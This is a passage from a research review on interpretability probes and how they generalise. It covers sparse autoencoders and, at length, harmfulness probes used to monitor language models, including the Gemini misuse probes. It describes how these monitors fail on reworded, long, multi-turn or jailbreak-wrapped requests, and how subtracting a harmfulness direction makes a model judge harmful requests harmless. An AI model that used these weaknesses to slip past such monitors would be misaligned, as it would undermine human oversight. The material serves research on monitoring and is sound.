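even though neither direction has captured anything. The probes in the experiment used logistic regression, which gave almost the same directions as subtracting averages when there were 10 training examples but differed more with 50. The figure of 0.5 is therefore only a rough guide. But the sinks and toilets are a fair comparison only if those two probes also had the same negatives.

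The choice of positives also makes the two probes more similar. The second probe's positives are images that scored highly along the first probe's direction, so the second probe is bound to point partly the same way, whatever cue the first one had learned. The experiment doesn't control for this or for the reuse of negatives. To measure the effect of reusing the negatives, the experimenters could have kept them and replaced the false positives with randomly chosen images without horses. To measure the effect of the positives, they could have collected false positives from a probe trained on random labels and used fresh negatives. Without such controls, it isn't possible to tell how much of the 0.62 similarity reflects shared cues in the images.

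The accuracy of 74% is better evidence, because chance properties of 50 negative images would not help a probe classify new ones. The second probes beat guessing by 24 points, about three quarters of the ordinary probes' 31. However, the false positives can share features that belong to the concept itself. Those for "car" showed roads and buildings, which are background, but those for "dog" seem to have shared the features of living animals, and fur and four legs are part of the intended rule for recognising a dog. The result therefore shows that a probe can score well without separating a concept from the things most easily confused with it, but not how much of the score comes from backgrounds.

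In another test, they kept the outlined object in each test image and replaced the background with a random image that didn't contain the concept.

| Training of the probe | Ordinary images | Replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Match the outline, ignoring position in the image | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The ordinary probes fell almost to chance. They may have relied on backgrounds such as pastures and roads, but the network may also represent a cut-out horse on a random background poorly. Even probes trained to respond at the object's location reached only about 60%, which suggests that better training examples alone might not solve the problem. Retraining the probes on images with random backgrounds, as Kirichenko and colleagues retrained last layers on balanced groups, would help distinguish the two explanations.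 The few points gained by training on outlines suggest some readout error, but the cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

They also tested whether a probe's evidence comes from the right place, on which the saliency maps of the bird models gave only suggestive evidence. They divided each probe's score among image positions and calculated the share of the positive part that lay inside the object's outline. It was 16% for ordinary probes and about 23% for probes trained on outlines. These shares are useful for comparing probes but hard to interpret alone, because 16% would be well above chance if horses filled 5% of their images on average and well below it if they filled 30%. Each position in a late layer also responds to a wide area of the image, so evidence located on the horse may still come partly from the pasture.

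Unlike other methods, the maps showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

Even so, the ordinary directions partly captured their concepts. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's probability for a dog breed in about 70% of cases, and for most unrelated classes in about half. More training examples made ordinary probes more accurate but barely improved directions formed by subtracting averages. If 99 of 100 positive examples have a spurious cue, the one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can move its boundary to fit it.

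### Simplified descriptions of a mechanism

Researchers also explain how parts of a network work, usually after simplifying them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such simplifications still match the original network on unfamiliar inputs.

The experiment used small language models trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict which bracket closes next, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. A model does this by attention, which draws information from earlier positions. At each position, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with a second list, called a key, at every earlier position, and it draws the most information from the positions whose keys match best.

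The original models were perfect on bracket structures they had seen in training and nearly perfect on new structures. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, they were about 75% accurate.

The experimenters then simplified the queries and keys in the second layer by keeping only the directions along which they varied most. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still almost always right but the simplified model often made different predictions, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't occur.

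A different simplification, in which each position drew all its information from the single best match, erred the other way. It agreed with the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone relying on it would have expected the original to fail less often than it did.

The first result probably arises because the leading directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are often enough for familiar sequences. New sequences require finer distinctions, but these account for little of the variation in the training data, so the simplification discards them. The same problem could affect any method that ranks features by how much of the activations they explain, including the reconstruction term in a sparse autoencoder.

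Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Models with simplified attention matched the originals less often on the new languages, even counting only the characters that the original predicted correctly. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so not every shift makes a simplified version less faithful to the original model.

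The code results and the new bracket structures are clear cases of readout error. In both, the original model gave the right answer, so it must have had the information that the description left out. With deeper nesting, the model itself made mistakes, and some of them did not show up in the description. All these models were small, with at most four layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on new kinds of input

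In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE units that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used Google's language model Gemma 2 and existing autoencoders with about 131,000 units. As candidates, they selected the units that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions of both kinds. They also trained linear probes on the same examples.

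On new SQuAD questions, the best units were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. The experimenters then tried both on four other datasets, without further training:

- IDK has more questions about short passages. A few of the best units matched the linear probe here.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and its unanswerable examples combine a question with a passage from a similar example. The units did badly.
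- The equation dataset asks for calculations such as n × t, where t may not have a value. Several units and the probe did well in the later of the two layers tested.
- The celebrity dataset asks for the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name. Some units did fairly well and the linear probe did badly.

When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they found a single unit with over 80% accuracy every time. Luck can't explain this, because if all 131,000 units performed at chance, the best would score only about 60% on a dataset of 500 examples. But at least in the earlier layer, the good units for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones the SQuAD search had found. They conclude that the standard search can fail even when good units exist.

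The conclusion is right for each dataset separately, but the results don't show that one unit works on all of them. The best unit for the celebrity questions may respond to famous names, and the best unit for the equations may respond to symbols without a value. Each would predict answerability on its own dataset and be useless on the other. Someone who read examples from only one dataset could still label that dataset's unit "unanswerable question".

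Combinations of up to five units were more accurate than the best single unit on SQuAD, but no better on the other datasets. Both units and probes stayed about as accurate when the instructions were rephrased in five ways. Ten linear probes trained on different samples of SQuAD had similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely, much as accuracy on altered images varied among networks trained with different random seeds.

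Within a single dataset, failing to find the good unit is a readout error, because the activations contained the information. It is unknown whether Gemma also has a general representation of answerability. If it doesn't, the word "answerability" covers several things that the model represents separately, and no unit will fit that name.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested an autoencoder on a class of images it had never seen. They took activations from DINOv3, an image model, for ten classes of photographs and trained autoencoders with and without the class "tench", a kind of fish. They scored each unit by F1, which combines precision (the share of images the unit selects that show a tench) with recall (the share of tench images it selects) and equals 1 for a perfect match.

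In a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of units active for each input, one unit reached an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench. When tench was left out, the best combination of units reached 0.80. In autoencoders with the penalty described earlier, leaving out tench lowered the best score from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. A detector built from those units would rarely be wrong when it reported a tench, but it would miss about two in five.

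This is a readout error, since only the autoencoder had lacked tench. A linear classifier fitted to the DINOv3 activations separated the tench images almost perfectly. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate this way, so a less distinct class might fare worse. The experimenters also needed labelled pictures of tench to choose the combination, and people naming features for unfamiliar inputs don't have such pictures.

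Zhang and colleagues also studied a concept with an exact definition, the first letter of a word. They ran 168,964 words and word pieces from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary through 36 autoencoders. For each letter, they took the most specific unit that was active on at least 70% of the words starting with it. That unit responded mostly to words with the right first letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". The units generally seemed to track something like "this letter occurs near the start", but no short description fitted them well.

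A test on held-out words would have hidden the mismatch. A language model wrote a rule to describe the unit for "b" from examples, and the rule scored an F1 of 0.93 on held-out words but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample had fixed numbers of words from each group, so it contained far too many words that activate the unit. That alone could produce most of the drop. Suppose a rule selects 95% of the words that activate a unit and 9% of the others. If half the words in a sample activate the unit, the F1 is 0.93. If only 5% do, the rule selects more wrong words than right ones and the F1 is 0.52. A name can therefore fail even on familiar words if the named property is rarer than it was in the sample.

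A linear probe identified the first letter from Gemma's activations with 95.8% accuracy, so most of the mismatch comes from reading out the letters rather than from how Gemma represents them. In one autoencoder, the main unit for "s" was silent on 682 words starting with that letter, and for 306 of them a unit for "st" was active instead. Researchers call this absorption, because a more specific unit takes over cases that the general one should cover. A person who named the general unit from its strongest examples would have no reason to expect these exceptions. Absorption affected 22% to 32% of the words that the probe had classified correctly in the largest Top-K autoencoders with only 20 to 40 active units, but no more than 2.4% in every Top-K autoencoder with at least 160.

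## The concept of harm in language models

A probe for harmful requests would be useful to any company that runs a language model. It reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no extra computation. Several groups have trained such probes and tested them on datasets of requests not used in training. Some probes ranked nearly all the harmful requests above the harmless ones, while others flagged fewer harmful requests than harmless ones.

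### Probes that missed harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's activations at the last token of a request. For the in-distribution tests, they mixed one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless requests and held out a fifth. Accuracy on the held-out requests was consistently above 98%.

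For the tests on new data, the probes were trained on harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of tasks for training assistants, and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They were then run on Dolly, which is harmless, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table shows the share of each test collection that the probes flagged as harmful, for three of the models. A good probe would flag almost nothing in Dolly and almost everything in the other two.

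| Model | Harmful training examples | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

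The probe that flagged nothing in HarmBench had scored 99.4% in-distribution. Larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes were reacting to wording. They trained simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases, and these scored between 84% and 100% in-distribution, mostly above 95%. So a probe's score of 98% on such a mixture is poor evidence that it has found anything beyond vocabulary. But these results don't show that the probes used vocabulary, and a word such as "bomb" is often part of what makes a request harmful.

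Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had scored at least 98.6% on the original requests recognised only 8% to 37% of the cleaned ones as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process. They conclude that the probes had learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

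The results show that wording matters a great deal, but they don't rule out a role for meaning. Suppose a request's form adds 4 points to its score, its harmful content adds 3, and the probe flags anything above 0. Cleaning the request lowers its score from 7 to 4, so the probe still flags it, even though it ranks every original above its cleaned version. The rewording experiment also lacks a control. A probe that calls any unfamiliar wording harmless would classify all the reworded harmless requests correctly. Measuring how much meaning contributed would require rewording the original harmful requests as well.

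### Thresholds and question marks

Each new collection contained only harmful or only harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues counted how many the probe classified correctly at its original threshold. If new requests of both kinds score lower than the training requests did, harmful ones can fall below the threshold and still score higher than harmless ones, in which case lowering the threshold would fix the probe.

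The figures for Dolly limit how much this can explain. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, 10.2% of Dolly scored above the threshold and all of HarmBench scored below it. Any threshold low enough to flag even one HarmBench request would therefore also flag at least a tenth of Dolly. The AUROC for separating the two datasets can't exceed 0.90, because that 10.2% of Dolly scores higher than every HarmBench request. The true value could be close to that limit or far below it.

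A difference in sentence form could account for much of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Wang and colleagues class Alpaca as instructions. A rule that flags questions as harmful would do well on a mixture of the two but miss HarmBench. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that the HarmBench requests in their own data were all instructions. They also found some questions in Alpaca, so a probe with 99.4% accuracy must have used something besides the question mark.

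BeaverTailsEval probably consists mostly of questions too. Wang and colleagues could separate it from Alpaca with 94% to 98% accuracy using only the first layer's activations, before the model has done much processing. A difference as superficial as the final punctuation mark might be enough for that. In other parts of the study, they used two collections of ordinary questions as harmless examples. Replacing Alpaca with one of these and repeating the test on HarmBench would show how much of the failure comes from sentence form.

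Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests. The researchers infer that the models can recognise harmfulness but the probes don't use this, which would be a readout error. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the models. All four datasets are well known and contain mostly clear cases, and the reported answers don't cover the cleaned requests or XSTest. The question may also cause a model to compute something that it doesn't compute when it simply reads a request. A simple probe that succeeds on unfamiliar requests without an added question would be better evidence of a readout error.

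### A probe that carried over, and sparse autoencoders that did not

Smith and colleagues trained such a probe on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Their harmful examples came from HarmBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, so the probe could have learned the same shortcut in reverse. Before the final experiments, they noticed that one of the SAE units that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and they evened out the formatting.

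They also added examples that separate harm from alarming text. Some were harmful requests with extra text meant to stop a model from refusing. Others put a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the request's words. A probe that reacts only to alarming words would mislabel these harmless tasks as harmful.

The new data combined AdvBench, harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, ordinary chat, and additions and harmless tasks of kinds not used in training. On these 3,850 examples, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 1.0 on the training data. So the activations contain information that separates harmful from harmless requests well beyond the training sample. This supports the view that the failures Wang and colleagues found were readout errors, although the two studies used different models and AdvBench resembles HarmBench in form. AUROC also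 measures only how well the probe ranks requests, not where its threshold lies.

Smith and colleagues found that no single SAE unit matched a linear probe, even on the training data. Combinations of about 20 units fitted the training data and were nearly perfect on held-out examples, but did worse than the probe on new data. The researchers had expected SAE units to do better there, because a linear probe can draw slightly on thousands of minor cues that a rule using a few meaningful units might ignore.

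Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, by 0.002 on held-out examples and by 0.048 on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the second gap only to 0.039. The lost information seems to matter mainly under distribution shift, as with the simplified bracket models.

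The linear probe benefited from cleaning that the SAE had made possible, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods. But the cleaning helped the SAE units too, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such spurious correlations. It reports that SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

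### Harmfulness and refusal

Models trained as assistants refuse most of the clearly harmful requests in these collections, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may track the model's upcoming refusal instead of the harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

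The researchers used requests that the models handle wrongly, either accepting a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Llama 3, for instance, refused to name the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. A refused harmless request should lie near other harmless requests if activations group by harmfulness, and near refused harmful requests if they group by refusal.

The answer depended on which token the activations came from. At the last token of the user's request, the exceptions were mostly grouped with requests that were equally harmful or harmless. A few tokens later, at the end of the standard text that marks the start of the assistant's turn, they were grouped with requests that received the same response. Earlier studies had usually taken activations from this later position and sometimes described them as representing harmfulness.

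Zhao and colleagues then subtracted average activations to get a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

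Both directions can cause refusals, so the experimenters designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the model starts treating a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction caused this change, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

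This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, though the comparison isn't exact. The experimenters added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to all tokens because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. They also had to adapt the question's wording to each model. As with any such intervention, the result covers only the kinds of request they tried.

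Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness measure into a detector and tested it on harmful texts from a moderation dataset published by OpenAI, many of which are statements rather than requests. For Qwen2 and Llama 3, it detected between 20% and 53% of the texts, depending on the category. In the "hate" category, the texts it rated least harmful include a passage presenting capitalism as a Jewish scheme. After the researchers added a small number of examples from the category being tested, for instance 50, it detected 83% to 96%.

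This improvement suggests a readout error, but the figures cover only harmful texts, so they can't rule out that the added examples made the detector flag more of everything. A detector that catches most harmful texts can also raise many false alarms. Without extra examples, the Llama 2 detector flagged about 80% to 94% of the same texts, but it classified only 35% of the safe messages in a collection of real chats as safe.

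### Fifty-five kinds of harm

The harmfulness directions also varied with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category in a collection of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this direction made the model judge hateful or violent requests harmless in every case. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked in 32% of cases, and subtracting the average of all categories worked in 52%. A direction labelled "harm" but computed from only one or two kinds of harm may therefore have much less effect on how the model judges other kinds.

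Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, divided the same collection more finely and came to a rather different picture. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 for each of 55 subcategories, such as weapons or employment scams, using ten harmful questions and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. To see how far the 55 directions coincide, they arranged the probes' weights in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₅₅. The ratio

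σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₅₅²)

is the share of the directions' total squared length that lies along a single line. It was at least 95% in every layer but one. If the 55 directions were equally long and equally similar to one another, any two would have a cosine of about 0.95.

They read this as a harmfulness subspace with essentially one dimension. But every probe had to separate questions in one collection from prompts in Alpaca, so a general difference between the two sources would also push all 55 probes in the same direction. Shared negative examples raised a similar problem for the probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on false positives. Shah, Angeline and colleagues also trained on every token, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the last token of each request. Most words in a question about weapons have nothing to do with weapons, so training on every token probably pushed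 the probes further towards features shared by the whole collection.

Their other tests fit this explanation. The probes' mean accuracy was 90% on held-out prompts but 65% on new data, which combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless school-level mathematics problems. The words that most activated the "weapon" probe included "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", along with "security" and "terrorism". The held-out figure is uncertain because each subcategory had only two held-out prompts, a tenth of its 20.

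The shared direction nevertheless affected behaviour. Moving the activations along it nearly eliminated harmful responses on a standard test, with a small loss of general ability. Removing it barely changed the share of safe responses, which rose from 89% to 91%, so the model evidently doesn't depend on this direction alone to recognise a harmful request. New probes trained after the removal were still highly accurate in-distribution, so at least one other direction separates the collections.

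### Probes in a deployed model

Google uses probes in some versions of Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for requests that would help with cyberattacks, a narrower concept than harm. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the main examples, which included harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened.

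Changes in input length caused the largest failures. A linear probe that averages its readings over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short inputs, but 99% of those in very long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% and 88% respectively. Neither probe was trained on long inputs. When a harmful passage is a small part of an input, an average over all the tokens hardly reflects it. The concept is the same in short and long inputs, and the activations may well register it in both, but the way the probes combine their readings doesn't suit the long ones.

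Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced the share of attacks it missed in them to 1.3%, but took about 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues got similar results by training on short inputs alone and changing how the probe combines its readings. The version they selected averages readings over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of attacks in long inputs. Taking the highest single reading can cause false alarms, because a long input is more likely to contain a stray high value. One probe that used this method flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

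When prompted to classify the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks and flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and flagged 6.7%. Wang and colleagues got near-perfect answers by asking models directly, but these error rates show that their result doesn't extend to a domain with many borderline cases. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks and flagged 6.7% of the harmless questions, but it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels, as Kramár and colleagues suspect for some of their data.

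Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks. The selected probe, which wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary short requests, would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be right. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set the threshold on separate validation data. They also tested a system in which the probe passes only uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combined system made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though with wide uncertainty.

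### Why the results differ

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) allows a closer comparison with Wang and colleagues. David and Fomin assembled 13 collections of attacks and ordinary chat, and tested on each one after training on the other 12. They ranked each collection's malicious requests against one shared pool of harmless ones, so the result does not depend on a threshold. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the AUC for HarmBench was 0.81. Wang and colleagues' probes for a model of the same family and size had flagged 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench.

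These figures are consistent because a probe can rank the requests moderately well and still put most of them below its threshold. A good AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful detector. David and Fomin describe their detection rate at a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless requests as within the range of an earlier study, which found 43%.

| Study | Training examples | Activations used | Result on new data |
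|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One harmful collection and Alpaca | Last token, last layer | 0% to 31% of HarmBench flagged |
| Shah, Angeline and colleagues | Ten questions per kind of harm and ten Alpaca prompts | All tokens | 65% mean accuracy |
| David and Fomin | Twelve collections | Last token, a late layer | AUC of 0.81 for HarmBench with Llama |
| Smith and colleagues | HarmBench and Alpaca, with cues removed and contrasting cases added | Highest reading in the request, layer 20 | AUROC of 0.999 |

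The rows of the table differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Comparisons within a single study are more informative because other factors stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues changed only the harmful training set, from ForbiddenQuestions to BeaverTailsEval, the share of HarmBench that their probe flagged for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 2.0% to 30.5%. Changing the layer had a smaller and less consistent effect. For Gemini, either adding long inputs to the training data or changing how the probe combined its readings removed most of the misses on long inputs.

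The training examples therefore seem to be the main cause of the probe's failures on new kinds of request, as the two-cue calculation suggests. Adding more collections helps only if their cues differ. If most collections of harmful requests consist of blunt instructions, a probe trained on a dozen of them may still rely on a shortcut.

David and Fomin also tested whether an added instruction makes the activations easier to classify. They appended a short text asking the model to sort the request into classes, then trained and tested the probe on the activations at the end of that text. On Llama, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and the average gain over nine collections was 3.8 points. An unrelated sentence of similar length brought no gain. Naming the classes "A" and "B" worked almost as well as naming them "malicious" and "benign", with an average gain of 3.6 points. So the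 model didn't need a definition of harm for the ranking to improve, and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe tracks true harmfulness.

### Labels that depend on a policy

Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a fuzzy concept that depends on the values of the labellers or of those who write their rules. They add that this would make it surprising that linear probes transferred so well. It is less surprising if their harmful datasets contain mostly requests that nearly everyone would call harmful. Ranking such requests perfectly would be little evidence of how a probe handles requests on which careful annotators disagree.

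The collection of harmful questions that Zhao and colleagues and Shah, Angeline and colleagues used includes the categories "political campaigning", "adult content" and "tax planning". These look more like one service's rules than kinds of harm. A company that sells tax software or publishes erotic fiction would set different rules, and any company may change its own. Suppose a probe flags 1,000 requests and 950 of them break the rules, including 200 that do so only because they ask for adult content. If the company then permits adult content, only 750 of those flags are still correct. Precision falls from 95% to 75%, although neither the requests nor the model has changed.

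When people change what they want the word "harm" to cover, the distribution shift is in the labels instead of the inputs. The resulting mismatch is therefore not clearly a readout error or a model error.

Even with fixed rules, harm is hard to separate from the properties that usually accompany it. A request can be harmful or not, sound alarming or not, and lead a model to refuse or not, which gives eight combinations. Most requests in AdvBench and Alpaca fall into two of them: harmful requests that sound alarming and that models refuse, and harmless requests that sound ordinary and that models answer. Training a probe on these two combinations alone provides no evidence about which of the three properties the probe should be named after.

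XSTest and the harmless security questions add requests that sound alarming but are harmless. Zhao and colleagues' exceptions separate harm from refusal. Harmful requests in calm language are the hardest to collect, because people often can't recognise them from the text. A question about a neighbour's daily routine may come from a friend planning a surprise party or from a stalker. If the harm depends on something the request doesn't contain, no feature of the activations can determine whether the request is harmful, and annotators have to use a rule about how much suspicion is enough to label it harmful.

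The choice of rule also affects how to describe a disagreement between a model and its labels. If a model's harmfulness reading does not rise when it answers a tax question, that is a model error under a policy that forbids tax advice, but the reading is correct under a policy that allows it.

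## The concepts of the user and of being tested

There is usually a definite answer to whether a user is over 64 or whether a prompt comes from a test, but the text often doesn't contain it. A model then has to guess from cues such as the user's hobbies or the layout of a question.

The name "user" is also ambiguous, because a feature with that name might track what kind of person is writing or which parts of a conversation the user wrote. A 2026 study found that models' internal representation of who is speaking follows writing style more than the markers that assign each passage a role. A feature that activates strongly on the user's turns might therefore be tracking casual prose.

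### Reading a user's age, gender and education

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model, to read a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable set of real chatbot conversations labeled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations. In a typical instruction, they asked for a conversation with a male user and said that it should reflect the user's gender.

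The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they appended the beginning of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. For the control probes, intended for steering, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message without adding text. On held-out conversations, the reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate and the control probes were 91% to 96% accurate.

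The reading probes became more accurate in later layers, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. However, the last token in every conversation is the word "is". Its activation contains nothing about the user until the layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the layers brought in only individual words.

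### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well the wording alone predicts the same attributes. The word classifiers in the table use weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, without any language model.

| Attribute | Word classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
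| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the word classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the word classifier. Simple word counts scored similarly close to the harm probes of Wang and colleagues.

Garg calls the score that simple inputs can reach the floor. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe recovers a share of the headroom equal to

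(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The true ceiling is unknown for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the gap between the floor and the ceiling is then 0.08, and the probe scores 0.02 above the floor, so it recovers about a quarter of the gap. But a difference of 0.02 is about ten of the 480 conversations Chen and colleagues used to test the gender probe, and the confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94. For education, the share is negative because the probe scores below the floor.

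The model may have a detailed representation of its user even when the floor is high, because it would also have formed that representation from the words and would get about the same score. The role-played users wrote in ways meant to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attribute.

The same method can also provide evidence in favor of a probe. In an earlier study, researchers trained probes for truth on statements comparing two numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97. Garg's word classifier, trained and tested in the same way, scored 0.49, which is chance, because wording that gives away the answer about numbers is useless for translations. The probes therefore closed 94% of the gap between the word classifier's score and a perfect score.

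For user attributes, Garg trained word classifiers on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested them on the Llama-2-Chat ones. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Garg infers that the classifiers relied partly on the writing style of the model that generated the text. The figures for gender don't support this, because a word classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scored only 0.77. Those conversations seem to reveal gender less clearly than the GPT-3.5 ones. Garg gives no scores for activation probes on this split, so it isn't known whether they would do better.

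### Real users

Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without further training, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) of 0.85, and the control probe reached 0.70. This is better evidence than the score of 0.94, because nobody had asked these people to write in a way that reflected their gender. But it also needs a baseline, because a word classifier trained on the role-played conversations might do well on Reddit too, where people mention their husbands and girlfriends. The control probe's lower score also leaves it unclear how much the model infers about gender when no added sentence prompts it to guess.

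In a further study, 19 people chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All the participants had degrees, 17 were under 35 and 11 were women. If the two oldest were under 65, a dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time for the whole group.

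Scores may have fallen from the held-out results partly because the highest possible score is lower, since someone choosing clothes for a party reveals less about their age than a character written to display it. Garg demonstrates this effect with small transformers that estimate an average from several noisy studies, a task where the highest possible score can be calculated exactly. The probe predicted the total weight of the evidence and was scored by R², the share of the target's variation that a prediction accounts for.

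| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Shifted data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third because the shifted data contained less information about the target. The share of the available information that the probe recovered did not fall. A lower score on unfamiliar inputs is therefore not enough to show that a probe's name no longer fits. For real conversations, however, nobody can calculate the highest possible score exactly.

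### What steering adds

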